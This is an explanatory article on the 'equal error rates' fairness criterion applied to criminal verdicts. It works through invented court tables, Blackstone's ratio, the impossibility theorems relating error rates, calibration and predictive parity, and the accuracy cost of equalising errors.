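# Equal error rates in criminal conviction: the cost in accuracy and the effect on mistaken convictions

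## A criminal court treated as a classifier

Equal error rates is a proposed standard of fairness for procedures that sort people into two classes. In a criminal court that meets the standard, the chance that an innocent defendant is convicted is the same for every group, and so is the chance that a guilty defendant is acquitted. The groups can be men and women, races, or any other division of defendants.

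Computer scientists developed the standard of equal error rates in the 2010s, mostly for software that predicts outcomes such as loan defaults or new arrests. The standard can also be applied to courts because, in broad terms, a court does what this software does. It takes in information about a person and returns one of two answers. Statisticians call any such procedure a classifier, whether a jury, a judge or a computer program carries it out. A court's answer is the verdict, which should match whether the defendant committed the crime.

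### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the court either convicts or acquits, so a trial has four possible outcomes. Suppose a court tries 1,000 men and 200 women in a year, and someone knows for certain which of them are guilty.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty men | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Innocent men | 40 | 160 | 200 |
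| Guilty women | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent women | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Each sex has its own two-by-two table here, and nearly every quantity in the debate over equal error rates is a fraction calculated from the table's cells.

| Measure | Computation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | guilty defendants ÷ all defendants | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 92% | 90% |
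| Wrongful conviction rate | innocent people convicted ÷ all innocent defendants | 20% | 10% |
| Wrongful acquittal rate | guilty people acquitted ÷ all guilty defendants | 5% | 10% |
| Share of mistaken convictions | innocent people convicted ÷ all people convicted | 5% | 10% |

The base rate describes defendants, and no conclusion about men and women in general follows from it. For software that predicts reoffending, the base rate is the share of a group who go on to reoffend. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) lists the terms other fields use for the two errors. A wrongful conviction corresponds to a false positive in medicine and a Type I error in statistics, and a wrongful acquittal corresponds to a false negative or a Type II error.

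The court is almost equally accurate for men and women, but its errors fall differently. An innocent man is twice as likely as an innocent woman to be convicted (20% against 10%), yet a convicted woman is twice as likely as a convicted man to be innocent (10% against 5%). The two comparisons use different denominators. The 40 innocent men convicted are a large part of the 200 innocent men on trial but a small part of the 800 men convicted. The wrongful conviction rate, which is the share of innocent defendants who are convicted, matters to an innocent person awaiting trial. Estimating how many prison inmates are innocent requires the share of mistaken convictions, which is the share of convicted defendants who are innocent.

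Two groups with identical error rates can still differ in the share of positive predictions that are wrong. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, constructed a hypothetical tool that predicts whether people released on parole will fail. It errs on 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed, for women and men alike. The groups differ only in that half of the women fail and two thirds of the men do. Of the 500 women the tool marks as failures, 200 (40%) succeed. Of the 800 men it marks as failures, 200 (25%) succeed.

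Writers on criminal justice do not always distinguish the denominators. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018), the legal philosopher Larry Laudan writes of a "false conviction rate" of about 3%, and his arithmetic shows that he means 3% of convictions. That figure alone does not determine an innocent defendant's risk of conviction. Suppose a court convicts 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 24 of the 800 are innocent. If 176 of the 200 people it acquits are also innocent, the wrongful conviction rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. If only 24 of the 200 are innocent, the rate is 24 out of 48, or 50%.

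### The standard of proof as a threshold

A court turns evidence of varying strength into one of two verdicts. A score is a number that expresses how strongly the evidence points to guilt, and a threshold is the score above which the court convicts. With a higher threshold, the court acquits more innocent defendants but also more guilty ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of innocent defendants convicted against the share of guilty defendants convicted at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the court along its curve, but reaching a better curve requires better evidence or a better reading of it.

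In law, the threshold is called the standard of proof. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only a preponderance of the evidence. Judges paraphrase the criminal standard in words such as "moral certainty", and some decline to define it. Legal probabilists, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* sets out, put a number on each standard. They hold that the probability of guilt given the evidence must exceed something like 95% in a criminal case but only 50% in a civil one. This gap helps explain how a criminal jury could acquit O.J. Simpson of murder and the victim's family could then win a civil suit over the same killing.

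The number can be derived from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given everything the court has heard. Count a wrongful acquittal as a loss of 1 and a wrongful conviction as a loss of 9. Convicting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is 9 × (1 − *p*). Acquitting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p*. Conviction does less expected harm when

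9 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 0.9.

A defendant who is 85% likely to be guilty should therefore go free, because convicting has an expected loss of 1.35 and acquitting has one of 0.85. At 95% the losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the court should convict. More generally, if a wrongful conviction is *s* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is *s* / (*s* + 1). Günther (2026) derives this formula for judges in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*.

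When the two errors are equally bad, *s* is 1 and the threshold drops to 50%. The court then convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. This rule maximises accuracy because it minimises the expected number of wrong verdicts, whatever the mix of defendants. A criminal court that requires 90% therefore gives up some accuracy on purpose, even without any requirement of fairness between groups.

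The derivation counts only the harm of mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. In a court, its threshold is the value of a correct acquittal plus the cost of a wrongful conviction, divided by the sum of all four quantities: these two, the value of a correct conviction and the cost of a wrongful acquittal. If each kind of correct verdict is worth 1 and the costs stay at 9 and 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 10/12, about 83%. Günther defends leaving the benefits out, arguing that a correct verdict of either kind gives defendants exactly what they deserve. That premise is retributive, and a reader who values convictions for the crimes they prevent has no reason to accept it. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, goes further and sets the proof requirement by its effects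 on behaviour outside the courtroom, where it can deter harmful acts but also discourage harmless ones.

### Blackstone's ratio

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known weighting of the two errors, writing that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. As a statement about costs, this sets *s* at 10 and the threshold at 10/11, or 91%. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects many other ratios. Matthew Hale's five, from the seventeenth century, corresponds to a threshold of 83%, and John Fortescue's twenty, from the fifteenth, to 95%. Benjamin Franklin's hundred corresponds to 99%. Maimonides, writing about executions in the twelfth century, preferred acquitting a thousand guilty people to killing one innocent person, which corresponds to 99.9%.

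DeKay shows that a court with a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted, not just Blackstone's ten to one. The ratio depends on how well juries tell guilty from innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose that the evidence makes each of 1,000 defendants 95% likely to be guilty. The court convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people, and frees nobody who is guilty. If the probability is 85% for each defendant instead, the court acquits them all, freeing about 850 guilty people and convicting no one.

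If the court's probabilities are sound, a threshold limits the share of convictions that are mistaken. When everyone convicted is at least 90% likely to be guilty, at most about 10% of the people convicted are innocent. The threshold does not limit the wrongful conviction rate, which is the share of innocent defendants who are convicted. In the court where every defendant was 95% likely to be guilty, every innocent defendant was convicted. The ordinary standard of proof therefore offers a different kind of protection from the one equal error rates would add.

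Some critics dispute that wrongful convictions deserve the extra weight. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the principle rose to prominence when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history gives it no compelling justification today. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, in a passage Volokh reprints, compared the maxim to giving soldiers bad guns on the grounds that it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. These objections affect how large *s* should be, but not how the threshold is derived from it.

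### Criteria for comparing groups

Once there is a table for each group, someone has to decide which of its entries should match. Three criteria recur in the literature.

Calibration within groups is a property of the score, before a threshold turns it into a verdict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that, in each group, the people who receive a given probability turn out positive at that rate. In a court, 70% of the men with a score of 70% must be guilty, and the same goes for women and for every other score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that a given score carry the same likelihood of being positive in both groups, whatever that likelihood is. Both requirements are weak. A program that gave every man in the invented court a score of 80% and every woman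 50% would be perfectly calibrated within groups, even though its scores would not distinguish the guilty from the innocent within either group.

Predictive parity, which applies after the threshold, requires the share of convictions that are mistaken to be the same in every group. The invented court violates it, since 5% of the men's convictions and 10% of the women's are mistaken. Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, because the scores above the threshold can be distributed differently in each group. Suppose a court convicts 400 men and 400 women, all with calibrated scores of either 92% or 98%. If 300 of the men score 98% and 300 of the women score 92%, about 14 of the men (3.5%) and 26 of the women (6.5%) are innocent.

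The equal error rates criterion requires every group to have the same wrongful conviction rate and the same wrongful acquittal rate. The invented court fails this criterion too. A court usually cannot meet all these criteria at once when base rates differ between groups, so the choice among them matters.

The last criterion has a confusing number of names, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent". The most common name is equalized odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which requires the decision to be independent of the group once the truth is known. Chouldechova, who studied the disputed American risk tool COMPAS, calls it "error rate balance". Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*,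 name the violation instead, calling unequal misclassification rates disparate mistreatment. Berk and colleagues use "conditional procedure accuracy equality" in the 2017 preprint of their parole article.

Two more names can mislead. Many authors use "separation", a term that *The Fairness Field Guide* credits to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, but in the preprint by Berk and colleagues the word means that perfect prediction is possible. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "classification parity" for a family of criteria that includes predictive parity and even equal conviction rates.

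Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker rule, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome. In a criminal court the favourable outcome is acquittal, so this rule would equalise the wrongful conviction rate across groups and let the wrongful acquittal rate differ.

### What the description leaves out

Real courts do not state a probability of guilt, and many legal theorists deny that a high probability is enough to convict. In their standard example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that this figure alone should not convict him. Comparisons between groups can raise the same problem. In the invented court, a male defendant is 80% likely to be guilty before any witness testifies, and a score that counted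 his sex against him would rest partly on the same kind of statistical evidence.

The table also counts only the people whom prosecutors bring to trial. Suppose that prosecutors drop the charges against 80 of the 90 innocent women whom the court would have acquitted. This spares those 80 women a trial and adds no convictions, but the wrongful conviction rate for women rises from 10% to 50%, because the court now convicts 10 of 20 innocent women instead of 10 of 100. Guilty pleas also fit the scheme badly. A plea can count as a conviction, but no judge or jury compared the evidence with a threshold. The defendant weighed an offer against the risk of a trial, and an innocent person may have reason to accept.

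The most serious gap is that nobody observes guilt. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, count it among the qualities that decision-makers care about but cannot see directly, so a data set has to record a stand-in. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that arrests and convictions are typically the only stand-ins available, and that police and courts may arrest and convict at different rates among people who committed the same offence. An outside researcher with complete records of the invented court would know that it convicted 800 men and acquitted 200, but not how many of the 800 were innocent. Both the wrongful conviction rate and the share of mistaken convictions depend on that number.

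## Theorems on what equal error rates rule out

When base rates differ between two groups, a court that makes mistakes cannot usually give both groups equal error rates and equal shares of mistaken convictions. The conflict is arithmetic, so it would remain even if someone knew which defendants were guilty. By the 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had shown that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). Computer scientists revived the subject in 2016, during the dispute over COMPAS.

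### From error rates to mistaken convictions

Let *b* be a group's base rate, *c* its wrongful conviction rate and *a* its wrongful acquittal rate. Out of all the group's defendants, the court convicts a fraction *b*(1 − *a*) who are guilty and a fraction (1 − *b*)*c* who are innocent. The share of mistaken convictions, *m*, is therefore

*m* = (1 − *b*)*c* / [(1 − *b*)*c* + *b*(1 − *a*)].

This applies Bayes' rule, which here turns the probability that an innocent person is convicted into the probability that a convicted person is innocent. Consider a court that tries 1,000 men, 80% of them guilty, and 1,000 women, 60% of them guilty. It meets the equal error rates standard, with both error rates at 10% for each sex.

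| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and convicted | 720 | 540 |
| Innocent and convicted | 20 | 40 |
| Guilty and acquitted | 80 | 60 |
| Innocent and acquitted | 180 | 360 |
| Share of mistaken convictions | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| Share of acquitted people who are guilty | 30.8% | 14.3% |

Innocent men and innocent women faced the same 10% risk of conviction, but a convicted woman was about two and a half times as likely as a convicted man to be innocent. Twice as many innocent women as innocent men stood trial, so twice as many were wrongly convicted. The court also convicted fewer guilty women than guilty men, which further raised the share of convicted women who were innocent.

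The direction of the gap does not depend on these particular numbers. Dividing the innocent people convicted by the guilty people convicted gives

*m* / (1 − *m*) = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*c* / (1 − *a*)].

With equal error rates, the factor *c* / (1 − *a*) is the same for both groups. The factor (1 − *b*) / *b* is larger for the group with the lower base rate, so that group must have the higher share of mistaken convictions. In the example, the women's ratio of innocent to guilty convicts is 2.67 times the men's, and it would still be if better evidence cut all the error rates to 1%. The shares of mistaken convictions would fall to 0.25% for men and 0.67% for women, and the gap would shrink from 4.2 percentage points to 0.4.

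Chouldechova solves the same equation for the wrongful conviction rate:

*c* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*m* / (1 − *m*)] × (1 − *a*).

If a court satisfies predictive parity, with 5% of convictions mistaken for each sex, and acquits 10% of guilty people of each sex, this form of the identity implies that it must convict 18.9% of innocent men and 7.1% of innocent women. Chouldechova used the identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. The tool roughly satisfied predictive parity, but 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so some imbalance in its error rates was unavoidable.

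### The proof for probability scores

The identity applies to verdicts. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove a similar theorem for scores between 0 and 1. They require calibration within groups and add two conditions. The average score of innocent people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of guilty people. These conditions generalise equal error rates, because if a court gives only scores of 0 and 1, the average score of innocent defendants is its wrongful conviction rate, and 1 minus the average score of guilty defendants is its wrongful acquittal rate.

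The proof begins by adding up a group's scores. Under calibration, ten people with a score of 0.7 include seven guilty people, and their scores also add up to seven. The same holds at every score, so the total of all scores in a group equals the number of guilty people in it. Let the group have *N* members, *g* of them guilty, and let *x* and *y* be the average scores of its innocent and guilty members. Then

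(*N* − *g*)*x* + *gy* = *g*, which rearranges to *x* = [*g* / (*N* − *g*)] × (1 − *y*).

For the men in the example, *g* / (*N* − *g*) is 800/200, or 4, so *x* = 4(1 − *y*). For the women it is 600/400, or 1.5, so *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*). If the averages are equal for men and women, the same *x* and *y* must satisfy both equations, and only *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 do. Every innocent person must then have a score of 0 and every guilty person a score of 1, so the evidence must be perfect.

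When evidence is imperfect and men and women have different rates of guilt, calibrated scores must differ on average between guilty men and guilty women, between innocent men and innocent women, or both. If guilty people of both sexes have an average score of 0.9, innocent men must average 0.4 and innocent women 0.15. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

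### Other criteria that conflict with equal error rates

The difficulty remains even if we give up predictive parity. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, considers a third criterion, the number of convictions divided by the number of guilty people. He imagines a test that flags 40% of a group in which 30% are guilty, and 10% of a group in which 20% are guilty. Most people would call this test harsher on the first group without asking which individuals it flagged.

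Equal error rates rule this criterion out as well. The number of convictions per guilty person is (1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *b*) / *b*, and the last term grows as the base rate falls. The court in the table convicts 92.5 men for every 100 guilty men and 96.7 women for every 100 guilty women. By this measure it is harsher on women, although its error rates are the same for both sexes.

Miconi also finds the conflict in the COMPAS data. The tool classed 58.8% of Black defendants as high risk, while 51.4% of all Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 34.8% and 39.3%.

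In Miconi's proof that the three criteria exclude one another, predictive value consists of two requirements, one for the people convicted and one for the people acquitted. A court can still satisfy parts of several criteria at once. The court where, for each sex, 5% of convictions are mistaken and 10% of guilty defendants are acquitted also convicts 94.7 people, guilty or innocent, for every 100 guilty defendants in each group. Because the base rates differ, so do its wrongful conviction rates (18.9% and 7.1%) and the share of acquitted people who are guilty. Miconi suggests that Blackstone's maxim favours equalising the wrongful conviction rate because it stresses the danger to an innocent defendant, but this is one reading, as the maxim does not mention groups.

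Philosophers have asked whether the theorem still holds if calibration is replaced by a weaker condition. Calibration requires scores to be correct as well as even-handed, and a critic could hold that fairness requires only even-handedness. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, study base rate tracking, a condition that Eva had defended earlier. It requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. In the example, scores that average 85% for men and 65% for women would satisfy it, because both averages are five points too high. Scores that are calibrated within groups always satisfy base rate tracking, since each group's average score equals its base rate, but scores can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated.

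The weaker condition still conflicts with equal error rates. Let *c* now stand for the average score of innocent people and *a* for 1 minus the average score of guilty people. A group's average score is (1 − *b*)*c* + *b*(1 − *a*), and subtracting the base rate leaves

average score − *b* = *c* − *b*(*c* + *a*).

If *c* and *a* are the same in both groups, the gap between the base rate and the average score can match across the groups only when the base rates are equal or when *c* and *a* are both zero. If *c* and *a* are both 10%, the average score is 74% for men, six points below their base rate of 80%, and 58% for women, two points below their base rate of 60%.

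Stewart and colleagues prove the same result when the condition compares ratios instead of differences. For yes-or-no verdicts, the ratio of average score to base rate is Miconi's number of convictions per guilty person, so the two papers reach the same result in different ways.

### Where the theorems do not apply

The conflict disappears when groups have equal base rates, because the formula for *m* contains only the base rate and the two error rates. Groups that match on all three also match on their share of mistaken convictions. A group's base rate depends on whom the police arrest and whom prosecutors charge. It may also respond to the conviction rule, though *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equalising base rates this way can require different stakes, such as penalties, for different groups.

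Perfect evidence also removes the conflict, since every error rate is then zero. If the evidence is good enough that courts never convict the innocent, but they sometimes free the guilty, part of the conflict remains. No convictions are mistaken in either group, so predictive parity holds alongside equal error rates, but the share of acquitted people who are guilty differs between the groups. If the court in the example convicted no innocent people and freed 30% of the guilty in each group, 55% of acquitted men and 31% of acquitted women would be guilty.

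Miconi sets aside trivial rules, which give everyone the same verdict. Of these, only acquitting everybody avoids a conflict with his third criterion. A court that does so has equal error rates and zero convictions per guilty person in both groups, and no convictions whose accuracy could differ. A court that convicts everybody also has equal error rates, but 20% of its convictions of men and 40% of its convictions of women are mistaken.

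### How large the conflict is

The older theorems establish that some criterion must fail, without giving the amount. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for it. They assume only global calibration: among all defendants with a score of 70%, men and women together, 70% are guilty. The men and the women with that score may still be guilty at different rates. Under this assumption,

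imbalance among the innocent + imbalance among the guilty + miscalibration = squared error × group difference.

Each term has an exact definition:

- Imbalance among the innocent is the average score of innocent men minus the average score of innocent women, multiplied by a weight. The weight is the innocent share of all defendants, times the share of innocent defendants who are men, times the share who are women.
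- Imbalance among the guilty is the same calculation for guilty defendants.
- Miscalibration compares men and women who have the same score. At each score it takes the guilty share of the men minus the guilty share of the women. The weight is the share of all defendants who have that score, times the male share of them, times the female share. The term adds up the results over all scores.
- Squared error is the average of (score − truth)², where truth is 1 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one.
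- The group difference is the share of guilty defendants who are men minus the share of innocent defendants who are men.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget." The weights are largest at scores where both groups are well represented, so a gap at a score that almost no women receive uses little of the budget.

The verdicts of the court in the table can be treated as scores by giving everyone convicted 95.5%, the guilty share of all the people convicted, and everyone acquitted 20.6%, the guilty share of all the people acquitted. The table below compares these scores with the calibrated scores from the proof above, where guilty people of both sexes average 0.9, innocent men 0.4 and innocent women 0.15.

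| | Equal error rates | Calibration within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance among the innocent | 0 | 0.0167 |
| Imbalance among the guilty | 0 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0201 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| Squared error | 0.0842 | 0.0700 |
| Group difference | 0.238 | 0.238 |

Men make up 1,400 − 600 = 800 of the 1,400 guilty defendants (57.1%) and 200 of the 600 innocent ones (33.3%), so the group difference is 0.238 in both columns. With equal error rates, the total consists entirely of miscalibration. About a third of it comes from convictions, where 2.7% of the men and 6.9% of the women are innocent. The rest comes from acquittals, where 30.8% of the men and 14.3% of the women are guilty. With calibration within groups, the total comes entirely from the higher scores of innocent men, which average 25 points more than those of innocent women.

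The proof rests on covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities go together. The miscalibration term is the part of the covariance between guilt and sex that remains among people with the same score. Global calibration makes the rest equal to the covariance between score and sex. The two imbalance terms combined are the part of that covariance that remains among people who are alike in guilt or innocence, and guilt itself accounts for the other part. Subtracting the part due to guilt from the covariance between guilt and sex leaves the sum of the miscalibration and imbalance terms, which equals the squared error times the group difference.

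The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan follows directly. If a score meets all their conditions, every term on the left is zero, so the right-hand side must be zero. Then either the squared error is zero, which means the evidence is perfect, or men are equally common among guilty and innocent defendants, which means the base rates are equal.

The identity also explains why better evidence eases each of these conflicts. The group difference is fixed once the defendants are in court, but better evidence lowers the squared error, and the total unfairness across the criteria falls in proportion. Adjusting the score without changing its squared error only moves unfairness from one term to another, and an adjustment that makes the score less accurate increases the total.

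Two features of the identity limit what a court could conclude from a small total. First, the terms can be positive or negative, so a large disadvantage for innocent men can cancel a large disadvantage for women elsewhere in the sum. Better evidence reduces the mathematically unavoidable unfairness, but a badly designed procedure can add more in both directions. Second, the identity measures accuracy by squared error, which does not always fall when the percentage of correct verdicts rises.

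The conflict is sharpest when the outcome has only two values, as guilt does. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the true outcome can be any number between 0 and 1. The score is 0.25 for everyone whose outcome is in the lower half of that range and 0.75 for everyone else, and the probability of belonging to a group depends only on which half a person's outcome is in. In both groups, people with the same outcome then have the same score, and people with the same score have the same average outcome. All the criteria hold even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the score is imperfect. A tool that estimates the size of a financial loss might conceivably work this way, but a verdict on a criminal charge could not.

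### Ways round the conflict

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a court can often have both calibrated scores and equal error rates in its verdicts, because the two requirements apply to separate outputs. In the example, the court could assign scores of 97.3% to the men it convicts, 93.1% to the women it convicts, 30.8% to the men it acquits and 14.3% to the women it acquits. These scores are calibrated within each sex. A single threshold of 90%, derived earlier from a 9-to-1 weighting of errors, reproduces the equal-error verdicts.

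Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works exactly when, in each group, the guilty share of the people convicted is at least as high as the threshold and the guilty share of the people acquitted is below it. The example would fail with a threshold of 95%, because only 93.1% of the convicted women are guilty. To meet that threshold and still convict 90% of guilty people, the court would have to reduce the wrongful conviction rate to 7.1% for both sexes. Better evidence makes such reductions possible, so the method works in more cases.

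The method does not resolve the original conflict over convictions. The shares of convictions that are mistaken are still 2.7% and 6.9%, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values must differ. They apply the same threshold to both groups, but their scores may depend on group membership, so a man and a woman with identical evidence can receive different scores. The verdicts also generally differ from those of the accuracy-maximising rule.

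Another way is to equalise only one of the two error rates. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) use the average scores of innocent people (*x*) and guilty people (*y*) and keep calibration within groups. Calibration fixes the ratio between the two kinds of error in each group, as in the equations *x* = 4(1 − *y*) and *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*). A score can therefore equalise one kind of error across the groups, but equalising both again requires perfect evidence.

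Their method makes scores less informative for the group with the smaller error. If innocent men's scores average 0.4 and innocent women's average 0.15, the court would pick 56% of women at random and replace their scores with 0.6, the women's base rate. The average for innocent women would rise to 0.4, matching the men's, but no man would be better off. The average for guilty women would fall from 0.9 to 0.73, creating a gap between men and women in the other error rate, which had been equal.

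Pleiss and colleagues regard this as unsatisfactory because the method withholds information about people at random. They also prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, provided that the original scores were the best available. Sometimes the method can't be used at all. In the COMPAS data, matching the groups on false positives would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving everyone the base rate. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most practical settings.

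A court that cares mainly about innocent people might try to equalise the wrongful conviction rate and the share of convictions that are mistaken, and let the wrongful acquittal rate differ. Chouldechova's identity implies that the court in the example could then convict guilty men only three eighths as often as guilty women. If it convicted 90% of guilty women, it would convict 34% of guilty men.

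Exact equality may also be unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that people who use these tools often accept small differences, and mention gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates. They show by calculation and with five real data sets that many classifiers come close to equality on both error rates and on predictive value, even when base rates differ moderately.

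For the court in the table, the shares of mistaken convictions differ by 4.2 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points but not one of 2. If all its error rates fell from 10% to 4%, the shares would be 1.0% and 2.7%, and the difference of 1.7 points would be within both tolerances.

Bell and colleagues also examine equalising accuracy. Accuracy is (1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*), so when two groups have the same error rates, the gap in accuracy between them is the difference between *a* and *c* multiplied by the difference in their base rates. The court in the table has no gap, because both its error rates are 10%. With a wrongful conviction rate of 5% and a wrongful acquittal rate of 15%, accuracy would be 87% for men and 89% for women, which is within a tolerance of 2 points.

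These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet their conditions only if the evidence is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. A court with error rates of 4% is close to perfect evidence. Whether its remaining gap is acceptable depends on how it is measured, because a convicted woman is still 2.6 times as likely as a convicted man to be innocent. Bell and colleagues also found near-equality easier to reach when a decision-maker has only a few places to fill, as with loans or job interviews, but criminal courts have no such limit on convictions.

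### Finite lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the data can take infinitely many values, no finite list of criteria can establish that a procedure treats two groups alike, even if the procedure meets every criterion exactly. Each criterion compares some average between the groups, such as the share of innocent people who score above 90%. Two groups can match on every average on the list and still differ on another, such as the share who score above 80%, even when their base rates are equal. The theorem does not establish that the remaining difference matters for justice, and Matsui Smola and Smola leave that to be judged in each application.

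Checking the error rates at every possible threshold would close this gap for scores, but when base rates differ, a calibrated score could pass all those checks only if it were perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola also bound the error of a calibrated score that passes only the *k* most informative checks of this type. The average distance between score and truth is at most 1 / (*d*√(*k* + 1)), where *d* is the difference in base rates. With base rates of 80% and 60%, it takes about 2,500 checks for this formula to guarantee an average distance of at most 0.1.

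## The accuracy cost of equal error rates, with a worked court

A court that gives up predictive parity can always find a rule with equal error rates, but using that rule usually leads to more mistakes. The size of the increase is easiest to see in an invented court, where we know exactly how strong the evidence is and how many defendants are guilty.

### The most accurate rule

The most accurate rule convicts any man or woman whose probability of guilt is above 50%. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version for pretrial detention. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above a single threshold, which depends on how the downsides of detention compare with the benefit of preventing crimes. Applying the same threshold to everyone generally produces unequal error rates.

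The reason is that a probability of guilt combines the evidence in the case with the base rate. Suppose a court tries 1,000 men, 800 of them guilty, and 1,000 women, 500 of them guilty. It sums up the evidence against each defendant in one number, *x*. For both sexes, *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 among innocent defendants and mean 2 among guilty ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

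The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a value of *x* is among the guilty than among the innocent. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives e^(2*x* − 2), so for a group with base rate *b*,

odds of guilt = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × e^(2*x* − 2).

Evidence of 0.5 is more typical of an innocent person than of a guilty one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.37. A woman's odds of guilt start at 1 and fall to 0.37, a probability of 27%. A man's start at 4 and fall to 1.47, or 60%. The court acquits the woman and convicts the man on the same evidence.

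Setting the odds to 1 gives the accuracy-maximising thresholds:

*x* = 1 − ½ ln[*b* / (1 − *b*)].

This is 0.31 for men and 1.00 for women. The court convicts 38% of innocent men and 16% of innocent women, and it acquits 5% of guilty men and 16% of guilty women. Overall, 86.5% of its verdicts are correct.

Any rule with equal error rates must give some of these defendants a different verdict. Reversing the verdict on a person whose probability of guilt is *p* lowers the expected number of correct verdicts by |2*p* − 1|. For example, if the court acquits a man who is 60% likely to be guilty, its chance of being right falls from 60% to 40%. Every reversal therefore lowers expected accuracy unless *p* is exactly 50%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues rule out that exception by assuming that no single probability is common among defendants. Under their assumption, a fairness constraint always lowers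 expected accuracy when the best unconstrained rule violates it.

### ROC curves and verdicts by lot

ROC curves make it easier to see which rules remain available. They plot the wrongful conviction rate on the horizontal axis and the share of guilty defendants convicted on the vertical axis. A court that acquits everybody is in the bottom left corner, one that convicts everybody is in the top right, and a perfect court is in the top left. A court that ignores the evidence and draws lots is on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of a court that uses evidence bows upwards from that diagonal.

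The curve does not depend on the base rate, so men and women in the worked court share one curve, but the accuracy-maximising rule puts them at different points on it. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold. Accuracy is highest where the slope equals the number of innocent defendants divided by the number of guilty ones. This ratio is 0.25 for the men and 1 for the women.

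Equal error rates require both groups to be at the same point on the chart. If the groups have different curves, the curves may meet only at the corners, and then no choice of thresholds gives a useful rule with equal error rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this problem by letting the court choose between thresholds at random. If the court tosses a fair coin to choose between two thresholds, its average error rates are halfway between the two corresponding points on the curve. Other probabilities give the other points on the line between them. The court can therefore reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) also uses this fact to design fair classifiers.

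The method then has three steps:

1. Find the area that the groups have in common. Its upper edge is, at each wrongful conviction rate, the lowest of the groups' curves.
2. Choose the point on that edge with the smallest total loss, given the costs of the two errors and the numbers of guilty and innocent defendants.
3. Bring each group to that point, with a single threshold if the point is on the group's own curve and with a lot between two thresholds if it is below.

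In the third step, the court always convicts a defendant whose evidence is above both thresholds, always acquits one whose evidence is below both, and uses the lot to decide the cases in between.

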